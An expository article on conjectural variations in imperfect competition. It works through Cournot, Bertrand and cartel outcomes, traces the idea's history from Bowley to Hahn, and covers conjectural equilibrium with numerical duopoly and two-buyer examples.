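# Conjectural variations: how traders' beliefs about price responses shape market equilibrium

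## Background: markets in which a trader moves the price

In economics, a conjectural variation is the change a firm expects in its rivals' output when it changes its own by one unit. The concept is part of the theory of imperfect competition, which covers markets where a single buyer or seller trades enough to move the price. A wheat farmer can ignore the effect of one harvest on the world price, unlike one of two companies supplying an island with electricity, or a fund that wants to buy a tenth of a company's shares by the end of the week. Traders this large need to estimate how far the price will move against them, but they usually lack the information to calculate it.

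### Demand, cost and the price taker

A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers want at each price. Economists often use the inverse demand function P(Q), which gives the price at which buyers will take a total quantity Q. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and marginal revenue is what a seller adds to its revenue by selling one more unit. A profit-maximizing seller increases output while marginal revenue exceeds marginal cost and stops where the two are equal.

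For a seller too small to affect the price P, marginal revenue equals P. A large seller's marginal revenue is lower than P, because selling an extra unit lowers the price of all its other units. If the price falls by b for each extra unit, with everyone else's quantity fixed, a seller of q units has a marginal revenue of P − bq. Here b measures the seller's price impact, and most of the theory of imperfect competition depends on the term bq.

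A price taker leaves that term out. *Strong Convergence to the Mean-Field Limit of A Finite Agent Equilibrium* (2020), a paper on securities markets, defines a price taker as someone who behaves on the assumption that their own trading has no price impact, and calls the assumption very natural when there are many traders. The definition concerns behaviour, so a large trader can meet it too. *Long-term Hydrothermal Bid-based Market Simulator* (2024), which models electricity auctions, counts as price takers both generators too small to affect the price and large ones that make offers as if the price were given. A trader that allows for its effect on the price is called a strategic trader.

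When everyone is a price taker and the price balances supply with demand, the market is in competitive equilibrium. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand* illustrates this with students trading second-hand textbooks. At $8, buyers want 24 books and sellers offer 24. Above $8, some sellers cannot find a buyer, so they have a reason to lower their price.

Economists judge such outcomes partly by total surplus, which is the most each unit's buyer would have paid minus the cost of making it, summed over all units traded. The price cancels out of this sum because whatever a buyer pays, a seller receives. Total surplus is therefore largest when output grows until the last unit is worth to its buyer exactly what it costs to make, which is where price-taking sellers stop. Pareto efficiency is a more cautious standard because it does not weigh one person's gain against another's loss. An allocation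 is Pareto efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. According to the University of Toronto's *Pareto efficiency*, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if every trader cares only about their own goods.

### Two sellers competing in quantities

In the sellers' example, two firms make identical products. Each unit costs 10 to make, there are no other costs, and inverse demand is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the two firms' total output. If both firms were price takers, they would expand output until the price fell to the marginal cost of 10, which happens when total output is 90.

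The standard account of what two strategic firms do instead dates from 1838, when the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, described two owners of identical mineral springs who sell to the same public. Each owner treats the other's output as given and picks the output that brings in the most money. Applied to the example, firm 1 earns (100 − q₁ − q₂ − 10)q₁. With q₂ fixed, one more unit raises this profit by 90 − 2q₁ − q₂, and the best output is the one that brings the expression to zero:

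q₁ = 45 − q₂/2

This is firm 1's best-response function (also called a reaction function), and firm 2's is the same with the subscripts swapped. Both hold at once only when q₁ = q₂ = 30. Total output is then 60 and the price is 40.

More than a century later, John Nash (1951) defined a more general equilibrium in *Non-Cooperative Games*. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose at random among their options. In modern terms, a Cournot equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which firms choose quantities.

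The two firms would earn more as a cartel. Acting as one seller, they would choose the total Q that maximises their joint profit, (90 − Q)Q. This total is 45, or 22.5 each, and sells at a price of 55. Cournot asked why two independent owners would not settle there, since both would earn more. They would not because each gains by departing from the arrangement. While firm 2 produces 22.5, firm 1's best response is 33.75, which raises its profit from 1,012.5 to about 1,139. Firm 2 would then change its output to about 28.1, and firm 1 would respond with about 30.9. The changes get smaller, and both outputs converge to 30. Cournot concluded that only a formal agreement could hold the owners at the cartel output.

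| Outcome | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 45 | 10 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |
| Cournot | 30 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Cartel | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |

Total surplus here includes the gains to both firms and buyers. Moving from the Cournot outcome to the competitive one would cost the firms 1,800 in total and gain buyers 2,250. The move alone is not a Pareto improvement, but buyers could pay the firms 2,000 and leave everyone better off. The Cournot outcome is therefore not Pareto efficient when such payments are possible.

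The reasoning that leads to 30 is odd because each firm assumes at every step of the adjustment that the other will stay put, yet the other moves each time. The assumption is true only once both firms have stopped adjusting. Cournot knew this, and described an owner who departs from the cartel output as making a mistake that is soon punished.

The price falls as the number of firms grows, and Cournot showed that it falls towards zero if production is costless. In the sellers' example, the price with n firms is 10 + 90/(n + 1), which is 19 with nine firms and 11 with 89. Price taking is therefore a good approximation when there are many firms. Cournot competition has a second flaw when firms' costs differ. Daughety points out in *Cournot Competition*, an entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, that the high-cost firm then produces an inefficiently large share of the total. In Daughety's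 example, where demand is 20 − Q and unit costs are 13 and 8, a small fall in the higher cost reduces total surplus because it shifts output towards the less efficient firm. The sellers' example avoids this problem because both firms have the same cost.

### Competing in prices

Textbooks compare Cournot's model with one named after Joseph Bertrand, a mathematician who reviewed Cournot's book in 1883. In Bertrand's model, each firm sets a price and treats its rival's price as fixed. Buyers all go to the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices match. Suppose both firms in the sellers' example charge 40, sell 30 units and earn 900. If one firm alone drops its price to 39, it sells 61 units and earns 1,769. A firm can gain by undercutting its rival in this way at any shared price above the unit cost of 10. Lecture notes from UC Davis state the general result that, when firms have the same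 unit cost, no firm charges less than that cost in equilibrium and at least two charge exactly that. Two firms are therefore enough to produce the competitive outcome.

The same demand and costs therefore give a price of 40 or a price of 10. The history suggests that this difference comes from what each firm assumes about its rival, rather than from whether firms choose quantities or prices. *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"* (Magnan de Bornier, 1992) returns to the original texts and finds that Cournot's owners do adjust the price, as a way of controlling how much they sell. Cournot specified that each owner takes the other's output as given. If a rival's output is fixed, the remaining demand belongs to the owner alone, so the owner can choose either a price or a quantity and reach the same outcome.

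On this account, Bertrand never proposed the Bertrand model. Bertrand misread Cournot, argued that undercutting would have no limit, and thought the owners would do better to collude. Magnan de Bornier credits the American economist Irving Fisher with first presenting the two assumptions together, in 1898, and deriving the competitive outcome from the assumption of fixed prices. Fisher believed neither assumption, writing that no one in business assumes a rival's output or price will stay constant, any more than a chess player assumes the opponent will sit still while losing a knight.

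Later work narrowed the gap between the two models without closing it. As Daughety recounts, Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) studied firms that first build capacity and then compete in prices, and found that they produce Cournot's quantities. Davidson and Deneckere (1986) showed that this result depends heavily on which customers go to which firm when the cheaper one runs out. If the firms' products differ, a price cut no longer captures every customer, so price competition stops short of the competitive outcome. In the simplest symmetric cases, it still yields more total surplus than quantity competition.

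### Two buyers facing a shared price

Large buyers have the same problem in reverse, since their purchases push the price up. *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* (2026) models traders who acquire something divisible, such as shares, currency or computing time, over multiple rounds. In each round they all pay the same price, which depends on everyone's trades so far.

The buyers' example simplifies this to one round and two buyers. Each values x units at 12x − x²/2, so an additional unit is worth 12 − x, which falls as the buyer acquires more. The price per unit equals total purchases X. For instance, suppliers might need a higher price for each further unit they sell.

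A price-taking buyer purchases until an additional unit is worth exactly its price, so 12 − x = P. With two identical buyers P = 2x, which gives x = 4 and a price of 8. A strategic buyer notices that an additional unit costs more than its price, because it also makes the buyer's other x units dearer. If the other buyer's purchases y stay fixed, the buyer's total bill is x(x + y), and one more unit adds 2x + y to it. Setting 12 − x equal to 2x + y gives the best response

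x = 4 − y/3

and the Nash equilibrium is 3 units each at a price of 6.

Each buyer's surplus (value minus payment) rises from 8 to 13.5. Whether this is an overall improvement depends on whether the suppliers' surplus also counts. The buyers hold back purchases to keep the price down, just as Cournot firms hold back output to keep it up.

### What a large trader cannot see

All of these calculations assumed that the traders knew a great deal. Firm 1 could work out its marginal revenue because it knew the demand curve and firm 2's output. In setting out the standard Cournot model, Daughety explicitly assumes that all of its elements are common knowledge among the firms, but notes that versions with incomplete information exist. The same assumption appears in applied work. *Market Power Mitigation in Two-stage Electricity Market* (2023) defines a strategic participant as one that anticipates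 the effect of its bid on prices and has complete knowledge of everyone else's bids.

Real traders seldom have the information to work out how the price responds to their own quantity, because firms' costs, buyers' preferences and everyone's plans for next month are usually private. A trader sees the price and its own quantity, and one such observation doesn't determine the slope of the demand line it faces. Suppose firm 1 is at the Cournot equilibrium, selling 30 units at a price of 40. If the price it can get is 70 − q₁, its marginal revenue is 10, equal to its marginal cost. If the price is instead 55 − q₁/2, 30 units still sell at 40, but marginal revenue is 25 and the firm ought to expand.

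A trader can learn only so much about its price impact by experimenting, because it sees one outcome at a time and other conditions usually change too. Suppose firm 1 raises its output from 30 to 32. If firm 2 stays at 30, the price falls by 2, to 38. If firm 2 has meanwhile cut its output to 29, its new best response, the price falls only to 39. If demand also rises by 1 that week, the price doesn't change, and firm 1 might conclude that it has no price impact. In financial markets, outside orders can also move the price. *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* models these as a flow, possibly random, that doesn't respond to any trader's strategy.

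A trader could ignore the slope and take the price as given. In *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, Vidal and Durfee simulated a market of artificial buyers and sellers to find out when a trader benefits from modeling the other traders instead of simply taking the price. They found that price volatility helped predict how much the more elaborate models were worth. But a price taker still acts as if the slope were zero, while the true slope for either firm in the sellers' example, with the other's output fixed, is −1.

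## Conjectural variation: a belief about how rivals respond

A slope of −1 is correct only if the other firm's output stays fixed. If firm i expects its rival, firm j, to react, it must also account for its conjectural variation, r. This is firm i's belief about dq_j/dq_i, where q_i is its own output and q_j is its rival's.

*Conjectural Variations and Competition Policy* (2011), a report by the consultancy RBB Economics for Britain's competition regulator, the Office of Fair Trading, gives the example of a firm considering cutting its output by 100 units. If the firm expects its rival to add 60 units in response, r is −0.6. The rival would offset most of the cut, so the price would rise less and the cut is less attractive. If the firm expects its rival to cut 50 units as well, r is 0.5 and the cut looks more profitable. Negative values of r therefore make competition more intense, and positive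 values soften it.

### The firm's calculation

Suppose firm i is deciding whether to sell one more unit. It would receive the price P for that unit. It expects total output Q to rise by 1 + r, which is its own unit plus the rival's response. Each unit of total output changes the price by P′(Q), the slope of the inverse demand curve, which is negative. The firm therefore expects the price to change by P′(Q)(1 + r), and this change affects all q_i units it already sells. Its best output is where the marginal revenue it expects equals its marginal cost:

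P + q_i P′(Q)(1 + r) = marginal cost

In the sellers' example, P′(Q) is −1 and marginal cost is 10, so firm 1's condition is 100 − q₁ − q₂ − (1 + r)q₁ = 10. Solving for q₁ gives

q₁ = (90 − q₂)/(2 + r)

If both firms have the same r, they produce the same amount, and each produces 90/(3 + r).

| r | What a firm expects if it adds one unit | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
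| −1 | Rival cuts one unit | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| −1/2 | Rival cuts half a unit | 36 | 28 | 648 |
| 0 | Rival does nothing | 30 | 40 | 900 |
| 1/2 | Rival adds half a unit | 25.7 | 48.6 | 992 |
| 1 | Rival adds one unit | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 |

The rows for −1, 0 and 1 reproduce the competitive, Cournot and cartel outcomes. At r = 1, a firm believes that its rival will match every unit it adds, so that two units reach the market. Since it sells half the total, it weighs the same trade-off as a cartel that owns both firms, even though it has no agreement with its rival.

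At r = −1, a firm believes its rival will offset any change in its output, so it thinks it cannot move the price. It wants to expand as long as the price is above 10, but at 10 it earns nothing on any unit and doesn't care how many it sells. *Exploring Duopoly Markets with Conjectural Variations* (Julien, Musy and Saïdi, 2014) points out that the split of the 90 units between the firms is then indeterminate, because unit costs are constant. Selling 45 each is only the symmetric case.

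A firm with r = −1 behaves like a price taker, but not for the same reason as a wheat farmer, and Rasmusen (1999) warns against confusing the two in *Conjectural Variation*. A farmer who plants more doesn't expect other farmers to cut back. The farm is so small that its effect on the price is negligible even if r is 0. Rasmusen also uses the example of Britain as a small oil producer facing the OPEC cartel. At r = −1, Britain believes that OPEC would cut its output to offset any extra British oil. At 0 it believes that OPEC wouldn't respond, and at 10 that OPEC would flood the market. The first-order condition doesn't rule out a value as high as 10. In the sellers' example, any r above 1 leads the firms to produce less than a cartel would and earn lower profits as a result.

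### Margins, market shares and elasticity

The first-order condition also links r to quantities that economists can sometimes measure. Moving marginal cost (MC) to the left gives P − MC = −q_i P′(Q)(1 + r). Dividing both sides by P, and multiplying and dividing the right side by Q, gives

(P − MC)/P = (q_i/Q) × (−Q P′(Q)/P) × (1 + r)

The left side is the price-cost margin as a share of the price, which economists call the Lerner index. The first factor on the right is the firm's market share, s_i. The second is one divided by the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by one percent. So

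(P − MC)/P = s_i(1 + r)/ε

At the Cournot outcome, the margin is 30/40, or 0.75. Each firm's market share is 1/2 and the elasticity is 40/60, so the right side with r = 0 is also 0.75. Raising r to 1 doubles 1 + r, but the margin rises only to 45/55, about 0.82, because demand is more elastic at the higher price. Empirical studies often estimate 1 + r, or a rescaled version of it, as a conduct parameter.

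### More than two firms

With n firms, r is the change a firm expects in the total output of its rivals. In the sellers' example, each firm then produces 90/(n + 1 + r). The competitive outcome still requires r = −1, but the cartel outcome now requires r = n − 1, meaning that the firm expects every rival to match it unit for unit. According to the Office of Fair Trading, this leads to the cartel output because each firm expects its market share to stay the same whatever it does, so it can earn more only by increasing the industry's total profit.

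The same r can therefore lead to different prices in industries with different numbers of firms. With two firms, r = 1 gives the cartel price of 55. With nine firms, it gives a price of about 26, not far above the Cournot price of 19. Cournot's result that the price falls towards cost as the number of firms grows also depends on r. If every firm expects all its rivals to match it, the price stays at 55 however many firms there are.

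### Unequal beliefs

The two firms need not have the same conjecture. If firm 1 has r₁ and firm 2 has r₂, solving their two conditions together gives

q₁ = 90(1 + r₂)/[(2 + r₁)(2 + r₂) − 1]

and the same expression with the subscripts swapped for q₂. Suppose firm 2 is a Cournot firm, with r₂ = 0. Its best response is 45 − q₁/2, so it gives up half a unit for every unit firm 1 adds. If firm 1 knows this, r₁ is −1/2. Firm 1 then produces 45 and firm 2 produces 22.5, at a price of 32.5. This is the outcome of a model by the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg (1934), in which a leader commits to an output and a follower observes it before choosing. The leader earns 1,012.5, as much as it would in the cartel, and the follower earns 506.25.

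Julien and colleagues state that a firm's profit falls as its own r rises and grows as its rival's r rises. Their profit formula supports the second claim for all values above −1, but the first only partly. With r₂ = 0, firm 1's profit is highest at r₁ = −1/2, so expecting its rival to cut output raises its profit only up to a point. At r₁ = −1, firm 1 supplies all 90 units at cost and earns nothing.

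Unequal beliefs also produce the cartel's total of 45, split unequally, whenever r₁ and r₂ multiply to 1. If r₁ is 2 and r₂ is 1/2, firm 1 produces 15 and firm 2 produces 30. The firm that expects the stronger matching response produces less, so its rival gets the larger share of the profit.

If both firms think of themselves as leaders, both have r = −1/2 and each produces 36. In some textbooks, each firm instead produces the leader's output of 45 because it wrongly expects its rival to produce 22.5, and the price falls to 10. In the conjectural version, each firm correctly expects its rival to produce 36, and r describes only how it believes its rival would respond if it changed its own output from 36. A conjectural variation is a slope, so it determines an output only when combined with a belief about the level of the rival's output.

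### Firms that set prices

For firms that choose prices, the conjecture is the change a firm expects in its rival's price when it raises its own by one unit. Suppose two similar firms sell different brands. Each loses 10 customers when it raises its price by 1, and gains 6 when the other does. A firm that expects no response therefore expects to lose 10 customers if it raises its price by 1. If it expects the rival to raise its price by half as much, it expects to lose only 7, so it charges more. If it expects the rival to match the full increase, it counts only the 4 customers who would leave both brands, which are the only losses a cartel would count. A firm that expects its rival to cut its price in response would charge less than one that expects no response. With several sellers, a table called a conjecture matrix can list these expectations.

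A zero conjecture about prices differs from a zero conjecture about quantities. In the Bertrand model, a firm that undercuts its rival very slightly expects to take its extra sales from the rival, leaving total sales almost unchanged. In terms of quantities, this is a conjecture of r close to −1, which is why the model leads to the competitive price.

### From rivals' responses to a price slope

A firm's belief about its rivals affects its output only through the price it expects. A firm with conjecture r acts as if each unit it adds changed the price by

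P′(Q)(1 + r)

This is its conjectured price slope. Menezes and Quiggin (2023), in *Competition in supply functions and conjectural variations*, describe the firm as behaving like a monopolist facing a demand line with this slope. In their model, marginal cost rises with output, and the steeper the rise, the less each firm produces. If marginal cost is constant, their solution reduces to 90/(3 + r) in the sellers' example.

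The translation gives a value of r for each of the two price lines that firm 1 could not tell apart when it sold 30 units at 40. The line 70 − q₁ has a slope of −1, so r = 0, and the line 55 − q₁/2 has a slope of −1/2, so r = −1/2.

The slope does not determine a unique belief about rivals. A firm might expect a slope of −1/2 because it thinks its rival will cut output by half a unit for each unit the firm adds, or because it expects no response but thinks demand itself has a slope of −1/2. Both beliefs lead to the same output. With many rivals, countless combinations of individual responses are compatible with a single slope. A trader that cares only about its own profit doesn't need to know which belief is right, as long as it has the slope.

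The same translation applies to buyers with the sign reversed. In the buyers' example, the price equals total purchases, so a buyer with conjecture r expects each unit it adds to raise the price by 1 + r. It buys until 12 − x = P + x(1 + r). Two buyers with the same r each purchase 12/(4 + r) units, which is the price-taking quantity of 4 at r = −1 and the Nash quantity of 3 at r = 0. At r = 1, each purchases 2.4 units, as they would in a cartel. The price is then 4.8 and each buyer's surplus is 14.4, compared with 13.5 at the Nash equilibrium.

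Some economists model what each firm believes about the price instead of what it believes about its rivals. Kalashnikov, Kalashnykova and Camacho do this in *Partially Mixed Duopoly and Oligopoly*, following an approach they credit to Bulavsky, who wanted to avoid the difficulties of conjectures about several rivals at once. Each firm has an "influence coefficient" v, the amount by which it expects the price to fall if it produces one more unit, and it produces until P − vq equals its marginal cost. To compare their results with earlier work, Kalashnikov and colleagues divide v by the steepness of the demand line. The result is 1 for a Cournot firm and 0 under perfect competition, so it equals 1 + r. In their example of six profit-maximizing electricity generators, the price is $14.76 when this number is 1 for every firm and $8.97 when it is 0.

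### From Bowley to Fellner

The idea dates from *The Mathematical Groundwork of Economics* (1924) by the English statistician Arthur Bowley. He wrote down the profit-maximizing conditions for two producers, each with a term for the other's response. Solving them requires knowing one firm's output as a function of the other's, which "depends on what each producer thinks the other is likely to do" (quoted in Hollway, *Conjectural Variations with Fewer Apologies*). Bowley left that question open and expected the price to oscillate unless the producers combined. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch named the concept in 1933. He worked with percentage changes and distinguished conjectural elasticities, which describe what a firm expects, from factual ones, which describe what actually happens.

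The gap between how firms expected rivals to respond and how rivals actually responded soon became the main difficulty. Stackelberg objected that Bowley's two response functions could not both exist in reality. Wassily Leontief, reviewing Stackelberg's book in 1936, described Cournot's duopoly as two followers and Bowley's as two would-be leaders. He added that two leaders could be in equilibrium if each happened to respond as the other expected, though he thought this improbable.

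Giocoli (2005), in *The escape from conjectural variations*, traces the debate from 1924 to 1949 and finds that most neoclassical economists refused to require that firms' beliefs match their rivals' actual responses. They thought this condition demanded too much of firms' ability to forecast, and it didn't explain how firms would reach the equilibrium.

In *Competition Among the Few* (1949), William Fellner described firms as "right for the wrong reasons". According to Krol, an economist at the University of Manchester, Fellner meant the firms in Cournot's adjustment process, but the Office of Fair Trading applies the phrase to conjectural variations in general. At the cartel outcome in the sellers' example, each firm correctly expects the other to produce 22.5, but wrongly believes that the other would match an extra unit. A rival with r = 1 has the best response (90 − q₁)/3, so it would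 cut its output by a third of a unit instead of raising it.

Hollway finds another oddity in Bowley's theory. Cournot's firms each have a reaction curve even though they expect no reaction. But if one of Bowley's firms has a complete belief about what its rival will produce at every level of its own output, it can calculate its best output without looking at what the rival actually does, so it has no reaction curve. The best responses used above avoid this result because they take the rival's actual output as given and use the conjecture only for the slope.

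### What one free number can explain

Some value of r fits any price from the competitive level to the cartel level, so finding an r that fits an observed price is not evidence for the theory. Suppose the two firms charge 48 and sell 26 units each. Their margin is 38, so 1 + r is 38/26 and r is about 0.46. A different r would have fitted a price of 20 or 50 just as well, because when demand and cost are known, r only restates the margin.

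The theory can be tested only if r stays the same when something else changes. If the unit cost rises from 10 to 19, the price should rise by 9 when r = −1, by 6 when r = 0 and by 4.5 when r = 1. An economist who had calculated r before the cost increase could check whether the price rose by the predicted amount. But the theory gives no reason to expect r to stay constant, because it doesn't explain where the belief comes from.

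Reiss and Wolak, whom Menezes and Quiggin quote, conclude that estimates of r are of little or no use for inferring how firms behave. In their view, r has a satisfactory economic meaning only in a few special cases, such as perfect competition, monopoly and Cournot. The Office of Fair Trading, by contrast, considers r useful for judging whether an industry is more or less competitive than a benchmark in which firms ignore each other's responses, but accepts that one can learn very little from r about the process behind the outcome.

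Its example is a cartel in which each firm keeps its output low because it fears that cheating would end the arrangement for good. Setting r = 1 reproduces the cartel price of 55, but no firm in this cartel expects its rival to match an increase at once. The rival would notice only in the next period, and would then abandon the cartel output permanently. If the firms came to care less about future profits, this threat could stop deterring them from cheating, and the price could fall to 40. A model with r fixed at 1 would still predict 55, because demand and costs would not have changed.

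## Conjectured price functions and conjectural equilibrium

A trader that only wants to predict how the price will move can hold a single belief about the price as a function of its own quantity, instead of a belief about each rival. This conjectured price function combines the effects of rivals' plans, suppliers' costs, other customers and anything else the trader cannot see.

### Constant, linear and general conjectures

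Under the simplest conjecture, a buyer expects to pay a constant price α per unit, however many units x it buys. Price takers act on this belief. A linear conjecture adds a slope, so the expected price is α + βx, with β positive if the buyer thinks its purchases push the price up. A seller of q units expects a price of α − βq. A general conjecture can be any function φ(x), including one with jumps.

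A single observation determines a constant conjecture but not a linear one, as when firm 1 could not tell the two price lines apart. After paying 6 each for 3 units, a buyer with a linear conjecture knows only that α + 3β = 6. A general conjecture must pass through the observed point but can take any values elsewhere.

In the buyers' example, where x units are worth 12x − x²/2, a buyer with a smooth conjecture φ(x) purchases until

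12 − x = φ(x) + xφ′(x)

This condition sets the value of one more unit equal to its expected cost. Only the level and slope of the conjecture at x enter it. The rest of the curve matters only because a much larger or smaller purchase might look better. A linear conjecture can therefore replace any smooth one near a given purchase.

In models of exchange, a trader must pay for what it gets with what it gives up, and its conjecture about the price changes the shape of this budget constraint. Suppose a buyer has 60 units of money. If it takes a price of 6 as given, buying x units leaves it with 60 − 6x, a straight line. If it is strategic and conjectures a price of 3 + x, it expects to have 60 − 3x − x² left, a curve that gets steeper as x grows. The line and the curve cross at 3 units, where the buyer has 42 left in either case. At that point, the price taker thinks another unit costs 6 and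 the strategic buyer thinks it costs 9. A fourth unit is worth about 9, so the strategic buyer stops at 3, while the price taker would like to buy 6.

### From Negishi's perceived demand to Hahn's conjectures

The economist Takashi Negishi brought such beliefs into general equilibrium theory, which studies all of an economy's markets at once. In *Monopolistic competition and general equilibrium* (1961), he gave each firm with market power a perceived demand curve in place of the true one. *General Equilibrium Concepts under Imperfect Competition* (d'Aspremont, Dos Santos Ferreira and Gérard-Varet, 1997) traces the suggestion to the economist Robert Triffin.

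Dehez, Drèze and Suzuki (2002), in *Imperfect Competition à la Negishi, also with Fixed Costs*, set out Negishi's assumption formally. A firm that trades quantities y expects the prices

p = Hy + K

For a firm with one product, K is the intercept α and H is the slope −β. For a firm with several products, H is a matrix that gives the expected effect of each quantity on each price. Both H and K can change with market conditions, but K is always set so that the formula gives the current price at the current quantity. The firm is therefore right about the level of demand but may be wrong about the slope.

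The alternative is to assume that firms know their true demand curves. In 1972 Gabszewicz and Vial defined a Cournot-Walras equilibrium, in which firms choose quantities, prices then adjust until every market clears, and each firm correctly predicts those prices before it chooses. As d'Aspremont and colleagues point out, a firm must be able to predict the prices in all markets, not only its own, for every quantity it might choose. The theory must also assume that each combination of quantities leads to only one set of market-clearing prices.

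Dehez and colleagues consider perceived demand more realistic than true demand in many situations, because few firms could calculate how a whole economy would react to them. They concede that Negishi's firms ignore their own uncertainty about the slope. Perceived demand also makes it easier to prove that an equilibrium exists. If a firm expects its demand curve to be a falling straight line and its production has no fixed costs or increasing returns, its expected profit has no separate peaks, so a small change in the market cannot make its best choice jump. True demand curves can produce several peaks. Canning and Jin (2004), in *Price Setting General Equilibrium with Intermediate Goods*, cite a 1977 result by Roberts and Sonnenschein that the standard assumptions about preferences and technology do not guarantee a Nash equilibrium among firms that use true demand curves.

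This convenience left Negishi's theory with less content. Canning and Jin object that almost any price or output could count as optimal if the slopes are unrestricted. The same problem arises when r is unrestricted.

The British economist Frank Hahn came to conjectures from a different problem. In the essay *Exercises in Conjectural Equilibria* (1978, first published in 1977), Hahn considers an economy in which people trade at "false" prices, meaning prices that do not balance supply and demand. Some traders then face a limit on how much they can buy or sell, as when a shop cannot sell all its stock at the going price. Hahn credits Kenneth Arrow with observing that such a trader stops acting as a perfect competitor, because it has to ask whether a different price would loosen the limit. Hahn calls the trader's answer a conjecture.

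Hahn's economy is in conjectural equilibrium when everyone makes the trades they want, given the limits they face, and no one expects to gain by changing a price. For example, a shop that thinks a price cut would attract hardly any customers leaves its price alone. Hahn found that an economy can have such an equilibrium even when it has a competitive one.

Conjectures in Hahn's theory give quantity as a function of price, while those in Negishi's give price as a function of quantity, but both describe traders' beliefs about the demand or supply they face. Hahn also wanted to explain where these beliefs come from. After working through several examples, he concluded that the search for "rational" conjectures was not fruitful. He thought the best one could hope for was that traders conjecture Marshallian schedules, which are ordinary demand and supply curves drawn with everything else held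 constant.

### The definition of conjectural equilibrium

The computer scientists Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, defined conjectural equilibrium broadly enough to cover buyers, sellers and agents outside markets. Each agent i chooses an action a_i. Together, the actions determine a state, and s_i(a₁, …, a_n) is the part that matters to agent i. The agent's utility U_i(s_i, a_i) depends only on this part and its own action. In a market with a single price, the action is a quantity and the state is the price.

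Agent i does not know the function s_i. It has a conjecture ŝ_i(a_i), which gives the state it expects for each action it might take. A set of actions a₁*, …, a_n*, together with the agents' conjectures, is a conjectural equilibrium if two conditions hold for every agent i:

1. The action a_i* maximizes U_i(ŝ_i(a_i), a_i).
2. The expected state matches the actual one, so that ŝ_i(a_i*) = s_i(a₁*, …, a_n*).

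The first condition uses the whole conjecture, because the agent compares all its possible actions. The second requires the conjecture to be correct only at the action the agent takes, so a fulfilled conjecture may be wrong about every other action. *Linearly Coupled Communication Games* (Su and van der Schaar, 2009) later applied the same definition to devices sharing a communication network.

A firm in the sellers' example can fail either condition. Suppose both firms sell 30 units at a price of 40, and firm 1 believes that its price is 55 − q₁/2. Firm 1 is right about the current price, but it expects a higher profit from selling 45 units, so the first condition fails. If it moves to 45 and firm 2 stays at 30, firm 1 expects a price of 32.5 but gets 25, so the second condition fails. If both firms keep the slope of −1/2 and revise only the intercept, they can reach an equilibrium in which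 each believes that its price is 46 − q/2. Each then sells 36 units at 28, as it expected.

### Competitive, Nash and self-confirming equilibrium

A competitive equilibrium is a conjectural equilibrium in which every conjecture is constant. The second condition then requires the constant to equal the market price. In the buyers' example, each price taker buys 4 units and correctly expects a price of 8. It wrongly expects that the price would also be 8 if it bought 3 units. The price would fall to 7 if the other buyer's purchases stayed the same.

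A Nash equilibrium corresponds to conjectures that are correct for every action, with the other agents' actions held fixed. At the Nash equilibrium of the buyers' example, the other buyer takes 3 units, so the true price is 3 + x when a buyer purchases x units. A buyer who conjectures this price function would correctly predict the price of any purchase it tried. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a conjectural equilibrium. A conjectural equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, because a fulfilled conjecture only has to be correct at the action the agent actually takes.

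Game theorists have a similar concept, self-confirming equilibrium, for games played in several moves. Each player's beliefs about the others are right along the path that play follows, but may be wrong about moves that no one makes. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs "superstitions". For example, a company might stay out of a market because it expects the incumbent to start a price war, and so never find out that the incumbent would have given way.

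Fudenberg and Levine find the same kind of false beliefs behind the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that statistical relationships observed under one policy may not hold under another. Experience can correct such a belief only if the belief leads people to test it. A policymaker who wrongly expects a change to work will try it and see the result, but one who wrongly expects it to fail has no reason to try it.

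A buyer that wrongly believes its purchases raise the price sharply is superstitious in much the same way, but conjectural equilibrium and self-confirming equilibrium differ in what they assume people know. Players in the standard version of self-confirming equilibrium know the rules of the game and see each other's moves. Suppose the two firms in the sellers' example choose their outputs at the same time, see each other's output and know the demand curve. They then have no unseen move to be wrong about, so only the Nash outcome of 30 units each is self-confirming. This would be true even if the outputs were hidden, because a firm that knows the demand curve can work out its rival's output from the price. The outcome of 36 units each can last only if the firms do not know how their quantities determine the price.

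### A continuum of equilibria with two buyers

Suppose both buyers have linear conjectures with the same slope β. Each expects to pay (α + βx)x for x units, so it buys until

12 − x = α + 2βx

The actual price equals total purchases, which are 2x. For the conjecture to be fulfilled, α + βx must equal 2x, so α = (2 − β)x. Substituting this into the first equation gives 12 − x = (2 + β)x, and therefore

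x = 12/(3 + β)

The slope can be chosen freely, and α takes whatever value makes the expected price correct. The table shows four of the resulting equilibria. Its last two columns compare the price a buyer would expect if it bought one more unit with the price it would actually face if the other buyer's purchases did not change.

| β | α | Units per buyer | Price, expected and actual | Surplus per buyer | Expected price with one more unit | Actual price with one more unit |
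|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5.14 | 3.43 | 6.86 | 11.8 | 7.36 | 7.86 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 13.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

The rows for β = 0, 1 and 2 are the price-taking, Nash and cartel outcomes, since β equals 1 + r in this example. In the cartel row, each buyer's α is 0, so it believes the good would be free if it bought nothing. In fact, the other buyer's 2.4 units would keep the price at 2.4, but a buyer could discover this only by leaving the market.

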